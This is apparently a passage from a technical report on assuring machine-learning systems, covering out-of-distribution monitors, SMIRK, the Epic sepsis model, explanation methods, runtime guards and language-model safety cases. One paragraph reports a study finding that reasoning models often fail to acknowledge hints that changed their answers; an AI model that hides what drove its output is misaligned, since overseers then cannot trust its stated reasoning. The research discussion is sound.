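A learned monitor usually scores how unusual each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Researchers test monitors on both in-scope and out-of-scope inputs. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near test sets, which contain similar but unseen kinds of object, from far ones, whose content or setting is very different. A common measure is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the monitor fails to flag when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-scope inputs.

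*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 methods for detecting out-of-scope images, using photographs from an industrial sorting machine. In one of its four tasks, the in-scope images show almonds. The best method overall, GRAM, examines activity in the image classifier's intermediate layers. The table shows the share of out-of-scope images that GRAM let through, averaged over the four tasks.

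| Out-of-scope images | When it rejects 5% of good items | When it rejects 1% of good items |
|---|---|---|
| Near: other foods | 36% | 55% |
| Far: non-food items such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% |
| Synthetic: camera faults and corrupted images | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Photographs from unrelated collections | 0% | 0% |

A widely used baseline, which relies on the classifier's highest output probability, accepted 69% of the near images and 61% of the far ones at the 5% setting. Some errors are hard to understand, such as GRAM accepting 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts in the almond task.

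Krumpl and colleagues report the 1% setting because few factories can afford to reject 5% of good product. The engine company would have a similar problem, because a monitor that flagged 5% of ordinary days would cause about 18 unnecessary inspections a year on each engine, in addition to the network's own false alarms.

Relying on a single overall score can be misleading. One method, ViM, ranks a far image as more unusual than an in-scope image about 94% of the time, yet it lets through 57% of the far images at the 1% setting.

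Results on other benchmarks vary widely with the test set. When the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) accepts 95% of in-scope images, it also accepts 61% of the images in one near set and 18% of those in one far set. With a different in-scope collection of small photographs, it rejects every handwritten digit but accepts 37% of the images from a similar collection of photographs.

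Object detectors have a further difficulty because they must first detect that an object is there. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), three methods used with a YOLO detector found 3–17% of unknown objects in a near set and 3–10% in a far one.

The 80% detection rate in the engine example happens to match GRAM's result on far images at the 5% setting. With GRAM's 64% rate on near images instead, the limit on the engine network's miss rate would be 8.0%. Both GRAM rates were measured on photographs, so neither is evidence about detection on engine vibrations.

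Detection also has theoretical limits. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that learning to detect out-of-scope inputs is impossible in several scenarios, although they note that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it can be impossible even when in-scope and out-of-scope inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between the two.

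A monitor can learn to tell in-scope inputs from out-of-scope ones if a fixed minimum distance separates the two groups. Even then, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless the in-scope inputs also lie within a region of limited size. Engine measurements may have no such gap, because loads and temperatures vary gradually. For some changes, the team can avoid the problem by writing the boundary down, for example as a permitted range of loads, so that no monitor has to learn it.

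### SMIRK's monitor

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that a Swedish group built for a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its software with a complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. The operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

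The system works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object and calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If the detector finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of written rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
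5. If enough confidence remains, the car brakes.

SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here by about 97%) and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests an out-of-scope input. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object on the road barely changed the error. They therefore gave it only the area around the detected object. They also switched it off for objects within 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

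The results on the verification images were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, but adding the monitor brings it within both limits. The monitor also makes the system miss pedestrians about 18 times as often. SMIRK does not brake for an object that the monitor rejects, so it will not brake for a real pedestrian whom the monitor flags. The formula from Kläs and colleagues, however, counts every flagged case as safe. Borg and colleagues judged that drivers could still brake for a pedestrian whom the system missed, but could do nothing about sudden unnecessary braking.

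The verification images show a simulated woman, child and male road worker, and most of the extra misses involved the road worker. With the monitor, the number of images with a missed road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000. For the woman, it rose only from 74 to 87. No road workers appear in the training images, so the monitor may have rejected him because of his clothes. The overall miss rate is well within its limit and does not show the difference between the people.

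In the full simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23 of them. It did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with another object. Those objects were all plain shapes such as cubes and cones, so the result is weak evidence about what the monitor would do with a deer or a plastic bag.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested an early version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

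Differences in patients and in the definition of sepsis may each explain part of the gap. A hospital that compared only its patients' ages and test results with those in Epic's data would not notice a difference in definitions.

Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the original version without the predictions it made after clinicians had begun to respond to possible sepsis. The remaining predictions ranked patients no better than chance. Some of the model's apparent skill probably came from records of what clinicians already suspected.

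The engine network could have the same weakness. An engineer who hears an odd noise may reduce the load before anyone records any damage, and the network could learn to respond to the lower load. It would then do well in a test on old records but give no useful warning on a ship where nobody had noticed the noise.

### Deciding when to test again

The company should decide before the sale which events will trigger a new check and who has to act. For the diesel network, the triggers might be:

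| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A planned change of fuel, oil, sensor or bearing type | Review the case before the change, and do not rely on the network until it covers the new conditions |
| The monitor flags twice as many days as it did in the test | Check the sensors, then find out which conditions have become more common |
| The share of days with warnings changes | Compare recent warnings with what engineers found |
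| A bearing fails without a warning | Investigate at once and restore any inspections the shipowner had reduced |
| The definition of damage changes | Relabel the test records and recalculate the miss rate |

Because missed failures are so rare, it is safer for the company to investigate every one, and decide separately whether to withdraw the network, than to wait for three. If the true miss rate is 5%, there is a 46% chance of at least one miss in 12 failures, so a single miss does not show that the network has become worse. Three or more misses would have only a 2% chance at that rate, but if the rate had risen to 20%, they would occur only 44% of the time, so a trigger of three would miss the change more often than not.

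Random inspections would be a poor way to find missed damage. If damage is present on 2 days in 1,000 and the network misses 5% of it, damage is present on only about one in 10,000 of the days without a warning. The company will learn more by examining every bearing that fails and checking whether the network had given a warning.

### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose the company retrains the network on more diesel data. Some of the old evidence still applies:

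| Evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Hazards and acceptable risk | Still valid if the use has not changed |
| Test results | Describe only the old version |
| Test records | Usable again if developers have neither trained on them nor tuned the network to them |
| Settings of the runtime monitor | Need a new check, because they may depend on the old training data |
| Evidence of how engineers respond | Needs a new check if warnings become more or less frequent |

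A new version can have a higher average score and still miss damage that the old version caught. Let p be the old version's miss rate, and c the share of damage cases in which the old version gives a warning and the new one does not. The new version's miss rate is then at most p + c.

The company can look for such cases by running both versions on the same ships while engineers see only the old version's warnings. Engineers would still inspect the engine whenever the new version dropped a warning, and the inspection would show whether the warning was correct. Even a few dropped warnings can matter. If damage is present on 2 days in 1,000 and the new version drops a warning on 1 day in 10,000, those days could include 5% of all days with damage. A trial with no damaged bearings would provide no information about c.

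Nirujan and colleagues describe automated release systems that block a new version of a model if it falls below a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. These systems can confirm that the new version passed a test, but someone still has to judge whether the test represents current conditions.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve certain updates before the manufacturer has made them. A law passed in December 2022 gave it this power. The agency explained how it applies to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

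- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each modification, with acceptance criteria
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without new submissions. Updates outside the plan may need a new submission. The planned changes should generally keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain an image-reading model on scans from more hospitals if the model still met the agreed accuracy on a separate test set.

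The engine company could write a similar plan, but retraining would be a poor change to include because 12 failures are too few to test each new version.

Lowering the score at which the network issues a warning would be easier to approve. Every day that produced a warning before would still produce one, so the miss rate could not rise. The only errors the change could add are false alarms, which the company can count using its 2,940 days labelled healthy. The plan would still need a limit on false alarms.

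### Learning during use

Most assurance methods, including AMLAS, exclude models that keep learning in service or cover them only briefly. One reason is that such a model can change faster than evidence about it can be collected. It would take 100 engines nearly six years to produce 59 failures, and a network that updated itself every week would go through about 300 versions in that time. If each ship's copy learned separately, there would also be 100 different networks to test.

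Labels from use are also biased, because engineers mainly open engines after a warning. The network would therefore receive many corrections for false alarms and very few for missed damage, and training on these labels could make it less and less likely to give a warning. A network that adapted to each engine's recent vibrations might also come to classify a slowly failing bearing as normal.

The company can still learn from operation by collecting data on board and retraining the network ashore. It would then test the new version and install it with its parameters fixed. Each installed version would have its own test results, and the company would keep the previous version in case it had to revert to it.

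## Models whose behaviour cannot be fully explained

Tests can show how often the engine network misses damage, but because the network is opaque, nobody can say why it issues a warning. The company could do without that explanation for diesel engines but needed it for ammonia engines, because it wanted to make a claim about them without having tested any.

### What explanation does in an assurance case

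An explanation can show that a model relies on relevant features. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes two medical models that did not. A pneumonia detector relied on features of chest X-rays that were specific to each hospital. A risk model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications, but did not account for the aggressive treatment they usually receive. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to treat might have withheld from these patients the care that kept their risk low.

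Explanations have three other uses. They can help developers find the cause of a failure, and they can help a user recognise a wrong output and overrule it. They can also support a claim about cases outside the test, as the ammonia proposal required. Many claims need none of this:

| Claim about the engine network | Does it need an explanation? |
|---|---|
| It misses at most 5% of damage cases on engines like those tested | No, if the company has enough independent failures |
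| A new version performs as well as the old one | No, because the company can test both |
| The company has corrected the cause of a missed failure | Yes, because a retrained network may catch the same case for an irrelevant reason |
| The engineer can overrule a false alarm | No, if the engineer can open the engine and look |
| Results from diesel engines apply to ammonia engines | Yes, unless the company has ammonia failures to test on |

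How useful a model's reasons are depends on the application. They would be more useful to a doctor who receives a sepsis alert and may have no quick way to check it. But *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), on deep learning in clinical decisions, points out that this argument assumes clinicians have the technical expertise to question a model.

Where a claim does need an explanation, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it describes what the model actually does. An engineer might find an explanation plausible because it matches how engineers think, even if the network works differently.

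### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The same training process can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a process underspecified and shows that the resulting models can behave very differently in use.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

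β − 1/D,

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from this period reveal the growth rate but not β or D. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 gives a rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the same equations predict that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 40% with the second.

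D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points, compared with half a point on the ordinary test.

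A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its performance on pixelated images. The problem also appeared in a medical application, where ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Underspecification differs from the asthma error, where the data supported the wrong conclusion and every model trained on them would probably have learned it. An underspecified training process may well produce a good model, but testing the models on similar data cannot show which one it is.

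The engine company could check for this by training 20 networks with different seeds and running them on recordings from healthy ammonia engines. If some networks issued constant warnings and others issued none, the diesel data would not have determined how a network behaves on ammonia. If all 20 agreed, the company would learn less, because they might all have learned the same irrelevant feature.

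The company could also change one input and see whether the output changes. For example, it could keep the vibrations recorded on a day when an engine was damaged and substitute the temperatures from a cooler day. If the warning disappeared, the network would be relying heavily on temperature. This test gives some of the information an explanation would, as long as a real engine could produce the combined readings.

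### How faithful explanations are

Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to an output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these scores using a technique from game theory. Suppose the engine network's warning score is 0.1 with neither vibration nor temperature data, 0.5 with vibration alone, 0.3 with temperature alone and 0.9 with both. Vibration adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.5. Temperature gets 0.3 by the same calculation. The two contributions add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

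The arithmetic is exact, but a network cannot run without its inputs, so somebody has to choose values to stand in for the missing vibration data. These could be zeros, the readings from an average day or the readings from a random day, and each choice can produce different scores.

Early doubts about attribution came from work on images. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, which should change any map that describes what the network has learned. It also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones.

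The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same when the parameters became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the images used, and that Guided BackProp passed a modified test with several objects in each picture. A failed check is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but a method that passes may still highlight the wrong features.

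Later research has not settled how to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that there is no true attribution to compare a result with. Researchers often remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes, but they again have to choose what to replace those inputs with. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which this choice changed the ranking of six attribution methods, and concludes that such measures are currently unreliable.

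Two problems are particularly relevant to engine data, which consist of measurements over time:

- *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used artificial signals in which the researchers knew which part mattered. Tests that altered the inputs often rated the attributions as better for one class when they were really better for the other. The engine company could therefore wrongly conclude that its explanations of warnings were more reliable than its explanations of healthy days. The experiments covered only simple signals and three attribution methods.
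- *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that SHAP mixes direct and indirect effects when each measurement depends on earlier ones. A bearing's temperature at noon affects its temperature at one o'clock, so a score for the noon reading may include influence that really came through the later one.

Some methods describe a model in terms of concepts that people recognise instead of single pixels or readings. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested several of them by adding an artificial clue to images, so that a model could increasingly ignore the real content. Scores from one method, TCAV, had no significant relationship with the model's actual reliance in either of two image collections. For some versions of another method, the relationship was positive in one collection and negative in the other.

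Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a network do. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, separates a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to name. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 such features with what happened when researchers altered the features directly. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores also did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The study tested one way of scoring features, so its results do not show how well other interpretability methods work.

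Language models can also state their reasoning in words. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would need evidence for the specific model under review. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, expresses doubt that AI models will be able to give meaningful explanations of their own behaviour.

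### An explanation test on real bearings

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) provides the most encouraging evidence for the engine company. It studies ball bearings with a crack in the outer ring. Every ball that rolls over the crack causes a small impact. Engineers can calculate how often these impacts occur from the bearing's shape and speed, then look for that frequency in the vibrations.

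Decker and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on artificially damaged bearings turning at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on real damage, and then on real damage at 900 revolutions per minute. They also tested a simple rule that reports a fault if enough of the vibration energy is at the expected frequency and its multiples. The table shows the share of faults each method found and, in brackets, the share of its fault reports that were correct.

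| Model | Artificial damage (training data) | Real damage | Real damage at 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% (99.2%) | 95.6% (98.8%) | 58.1% (99.4%) |
| Recurrent network | 99.3% (99.5%) | 81.4% (99.1%) | 52.4% (99.6%) |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% (98.0%) | 63.9% (95.8%) | 46.2% (48.7%) |
| Frequency rule | 81.5% (94.9%) | 75.1% (70.1%) | 84.4% (65.7%) |

The three networks are almost indistinguishable on the training data but very different on real damage. To see whether explanations could have predicted this, Decker and colleagues converted the attribution scores from points in time to frequencies. They then calculated

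informative share = attribution at the fault frequency and its multiples / total attribution.

For faults that the frequency rule could detect, the convolutional network had the highest share and the fully connected network the lowest. The networks ranked in the same order for performance on real damage, so an engineer who chose the network with the highest share would have chosen the one that performed best on that damage.

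However, three networks would match a given order by chance one time in six, and the real damage came from only five bearings. Even the convolutional network missed 42% of faults at the new speed. The explanation helped to choose between networks, but it could not show that the chosen one was good enough for new conditions. The engine company would also need a different physical sign if its network monitors plain bearings, which have no balls and usually support the crankshafts of large ship engines.

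Attributions are more useful for finding a fault in a model than for showing that it has none. If they suggest that a pneumonia detector relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, developers can cover the label and test the detector again. If they highlight only the lungs, developers have no similar test to show that the detector ignores every irrelevant feature.

### Interpretable models or opaque ones

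Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the problem by using models that people can follow from the start, such as short scoring rules. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, since one that was always right could replace the model. Rudin also argues that interpretable models often perform about as well as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure.

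The asthma error supports her argument, because a doctor reading a scoring rule would see that asthma subtracted points and could remove that line.

Her argument is weaker for raw vibration data, because single readings mean little to anyone. In Decker and colleagues' test on real damage, the convolutional network found far more faults than the interpretable frequency rule and raised fewer false alarms. At 900 revolutions per minute, the rule found more faults, but a third of its reports were wrong, and Decker and colleagues had tuned its threshold on the same data. The company should therefore try an interpretable model, but it may have to accept more missed damage or more false alarms.

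*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that current explanations are too unreliable to justify individual medical decisions, and recommends thoroughly validating the model's results instead. Medicine already accepts some drugs on the evidence of trials even though nobody fully understands how they work. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) agrees that a model can have other desirable properties without being explainable, and says that the benefits of explanation still need to be proven in practice.

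The argument for relying on outcome evidence instead of an explanation is strongest where outcomes are frequent and the model is used in the conditions of the trial. The Epic sepsis model shows how results can change when another hospital records its patients differently, whereas a drug has the same chemical composition in both hospitals. For the engine network, the harder problem is that 59 independent failures could take years to collect, and until a company has that evidence, it can't use it in place of an explanation.

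A third group treats explanation as one kind of evidence among several. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides an argument pattern for the claim that a model is interpretable enough. Its users have to justify the method and format of the explanation for a particular time, setting and audience. For example, an attribution chart that helps a developer in the office may be useless to a ship's engineer on night watch.

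*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) uses explanation methods to support a safety argument for a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. It finds the methods valuable but not sufficient on their own.

This approach makes good use of imperfect evidence, but a weak explanation can make a case look stronger than it is. A reviewer can test for this by removing the explanation and seeing which claims still have support. The 5% claim for diesel engines would keep almost all of its support, because it rests on tests. The claim that diesel results apply to ammonia engines would lose its only support, so the explanation would have to be much better than current methods can show it to be.

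### Building safety around the model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how much a system needs to depend on the model. Conventional safety engineering requires near-complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to surround the learned component with simpler ones that engineers understand, which they call guards (also known as runtime monitors).

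Adelard describes three claims that a company could make instead of explaining its model: that the model's failures are harmless, that other components or people would prevent the harm, or that the model prevents more serious risks than it creates. A company that claims harmlessness must still show that the model is useful, since a random number generator with safe outputs would be harmless too.

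#### Formal proof of local robustness

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2021), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, place formal verification alongside testing, after training and before the model becomes part of a larger system. A common property to prove is local robustness. If h is the network and x an input, the claim is that

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in which no reading differs from x by more than ε.

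A test can try only some of these inputs, whereas a proof covers them all.

For example, a small network might receive a vibration reading v and a temperature reading t, calculate a = max(0, 2v − t) and b = max(0, v − t), and issue a warning if the score a − b is above 0.8. At v = 1 and t = 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the network issues a warning. If each reading can vary by up to 0.1, a lies between 1.2 and 1.8, and b between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest score consistent with these ranges is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so bounding a and b separately cannot prove that the network will always issue the warning.

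In fact it does remain, because a and b are both positive throughout, so a − b = v, which never falls below 0.9. The method failed because it combined the lowest a with the highest b, which no single pair of readings produces. Such errors can grow from layer to layer in a large network. An exact method avoids them by considering separately whether each unit is zero or positive, but even 30 units can produce more than a billion combinations.

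For the engine network, a proof around each of the 60 damaged days would show that small sensor errors could not cancel those warnings. It would not show that the network can detect a thirteenth failure, or that ε covers the sensor errors that occur in practice. A network that issued a warning for every input would also be perfectly robust. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the property people want is an accurate picture of the world, not robustness.

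#### A conventionally assured guard

A guard works well when the safe limits are easy to measure. Suppose a learned model flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain area. Ordinary navigation equipment can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back. No explanation of the model is then needed to show that the aircraft will stay in the area, but the guard does not ensure that the aircraft does anything useful there.

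A self-driving car is harder to guard because its limits depend on where other people and vehicles are. Its cameras and other sensors feed a perception system, which uses machine learning to build a model of the surroundings. If the guard uses the same model and a pedestrian is missing from it, the guard will not block a path that hits the pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, switching between some of these more than once, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same information would have had the same problem.

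The designers could give the guard its own simple perception, such as a radar that brakes for anything ahead. Engineers can assure such a guard, but it may brake too often and too hard, and it does not cover every danger. The American Automobile Association tested existing emergency brakes and found that they were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A guard that recognises more of its surroundings will probably need machine learning itself, and engineers would then have to assure that learned component too.

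Bloomfield and Rushby's cleanest solution is to change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists. Where that is impossible, they suggest using different guards for different conditions, such as one for traffic jams and another for motorways. Engineers then also have to assure the component that selects the right guard.

#### A diverse backup

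A second learned system, with different sensors or training data, will often catch the main one's errors. But as the test-set arithmetic showed, a company can't multiply the two failure rates to get a combined rate. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use the second system to reduce how often the guard has to act, and still base the safety claim on the guard.

Suppose a car's simple guard would have to brake hard once every 100 hours. If a second learned system resolved nine out of ten of these situations earlier and more gently, the guard would act only once every 1,000 hours. If the learned system resolved fewer than that, the ride would be less comfortable, but the safety claim would still hold as long as the guard worked every time. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, with a control system, a limiting system and a shutdown system. All three use conventional software, so their record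 is only indirect evidence for an arrangement with learned components.

#### A limited role with a human decision

If the model only advises, its outputs can't cause harm until somebody acts on them. It still has to be shown that people will notice its mistakes. Adelard warns that human supervision works only if the supervisor can tell when to intervene and still has time to reach a safe state. It also warns that organisations sometimes put a person in this role mainly to take the blame.

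The engine network already has this limited role. The engineer decides whether to act on its warnings, which protects the ship against unnecessary shutdowns but not against damage the network misses, because it then gives no warning.

### An oil-temperature alarm for the engine

A conventional guard could fill that gap. In the earlier heat balance, each kilowatt of friction warmed the bearing's oil by one degree. If a healthy bearing produces 5 kilowatts, its oil warms by 5 degrees, so the company could set an alarm at a rise of 8 degrees, using sensors separate from the network's. The alarm needs no learned perception because the temperature can be measured directly.

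The safety claim would then be that the alarm sounds in time for the crew to stop the engine. Suppose a bearing seizes at 15 kilowatts. If friction grows by 1 kilowatt per hour, the crew has seven hours after the alarm. If it grows by 10 kilowatts per hour, they have 42 minutes, which may be too little time for a ship in a narrow channel. Engineers can test most of this without a damaged bearing by heating the oil and timing the response.

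Some damage, such as a fine crack, may produce too little heat to set off the alarm. If at most 5% of damage cases are missed by the alarm or reported too late, the system meets its requirement even if the network catches nothing. If the share is 10%, the network has to catch at least half of those cases. Testing it on five such cases would be enough to show this if it caught them all, because a network that missed half of such cases would catch all five only 3% of the time.

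Only one failure in ten would be of this kind, so the company would need about 50 failures to find five, which is not many fewer than 59. It would probably do better to add a second conventional sensor, such as one that detects metal particles in the oil, and try to bring r below 5%.

Showing that r is below 5% by sampling alone would again require 59 failures without a miss. This time, the company can use old records from any engine with the same bearings and a log of oil temperatures, as long as nobody used those records to set the alarm. The evidence also remains valid when the company updates the network.

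The alarm would make the network's opacity much less of an obstacle on ammonia engines. But the company could not reuse the value of r from diesel engines until it had settled the earlier doubts about the heat balance, so the crews would have to continue their normal inspections until then.

The alarm would also not prevent the network's false alarms and would add some of its own, so the limit on false alarms would have to cover both systems together. But the company could measure the combined false-alarm rate on healthy ammonia engines, without waiting for a failure.

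## Models with no fixed use or operating domain

The oil-temperature alarm can protect the engine because the network has one task and the team knows what happens when the network fails. A general-purpose language model has no fixed task, because its developer trains it to predict text and customers then use it to summarise contracts, write software or explain an engine fault. AMLAS excludes such models from its scope.

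Suppose the engine company adds a language model to its product as an assistant. The ship's engineer can ask it about a warning and get advice on inspecting the engine. The company buys access to the model from a provider, which sells the same model to thousands of other businesses.

### Where a framework built on a stated use breaks

AMLAS starts from safety requirements, which engineers derive from the hazards of one system. For the ship's assistant, one hazard is advice to open an engine that still has ammonia in its fuel lines. For a model that scores bids for government contracts, one is an unfair award. The provider cannot work out the hazards of one use from those of the other, and customers will find more uses after release. Some hazards also come from abilities that nobody planned. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for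 AI Systems* that developers discover a language model's capabilities after training, and that its behaviour changes with the prompt and the tools it can use.

A model without a stated use has no operating domain, so nobody can say which inputs the tests should cover. The road-sign team had 1,728 combinations of conditions and knew where to collect images of them. But a language model accepts any text, and the mix of texts changes with every new customer. The provider could test the model on a random sample of last month's conversations, but the engine company would learn little from the results if no ships' engineers were among the users.

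Testers also lack a single set of correct labels. An engineer can open a bearing and see whether it is damaged, but a question about how to inspect the bearing may have dozens of acceptable answers. Testers often compare the model with human experts or an older system instead, but Lee and colleagues note that nobody may ever have validated the experts or the older system.

Finally, the provider and the company that deploys the model each hold half the evidence:

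| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| How it trained the model, and on what data | The instructions and tools it gives the model |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Who the users are and what they ask |
| When the model will change, and how | What happens after a wrong answer |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the provider's half. It covers catastrophic risks under California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. Bad advice about one ship's fuel lines is far too small a harm to fall under either category, so the engine company has to assess that risk itself.

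In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a matrix that shows who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. They tried their method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They consider the results encouraging but early. The matrix could help the engine company decide which documents to request, but the provider might still refuse to supply them.

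### Assuring the application

The engine company can treat the model as a bought-in part of uncertain quality. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with how engineers have long handled "software of uncertain pedigree", meaning software whose development they cannot check. Bloomfield and Rushby place assurance cases on a spectrum by how much each relies on the model itself behaving well, with no reliance at one end.

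A short argument of this kind for the assistant might run as follows:

1. The claim is that the assistant's advice will not cause an engineer to open an engine that contains ammonia.
2. The company assumes that the model may give any advice at all, including advice to skip clearing the fuel lines.
3. The company fits the ammonia lock suggested earlier, which stays shut until its sensor detects no ammonia.
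4. The assistant has no connection to the lock or the sensor.
5. The claim therefore holds if the lock works, whatever the model's output.

The company can test the lock and inspect the wiring, and this evidence remains valid when the provider updates the model.

The argument is weakest where the lock offers no protection. The engineer can type any question, including whether a bearing warning is worth acting on, and the assistant might wrongly answer no. If the network misses a share m of damage cases, and the assistant talks the engineer out of a share t of the correct warnings, the whole system misses

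m + (1 − m) × t.

To stay within 5%, the company might allow 4% for m and 1% for t. By the earlier arithmetic, it would then need 74 independent failures without a miss, instead of 59, and 299 independent test conversations in which the assistant never dismissed a correct warning. Conversations are much easier to stage than bearing failures, but they have to resemble what a tired engineer would type during a night watch.

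A simpler solution is to limit the assistant to selecting from a list of approved inspection procedures, and have ordinary software display the company's own text. The assistant might still select the wrong procedure, but it could not generate one of its own. The company would lose much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

In other applications the text itself causes the harm, as with bad legal advice, so there is no later action to lock out. For general-purpose models, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, which means detecting failures and recovering from them. They accept this approach only where some failures are tolerable.

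### Making claims about the model itself

The provider cannot fit a lock to every customer's engine, so it needs claims that hold in any use. One such claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Lee and colleagues cite an existing template that argues this for cyberattacks. A shortened version, applied to ships, could be:

1. Specialists list the ways in which someone could use the model to attack a ship's control system.
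2. For each way, they choose test tasks that any model capable of such an attack could also do.
3. Testers try hard to get the model to do the tasks, using good prompts and suitable tools.
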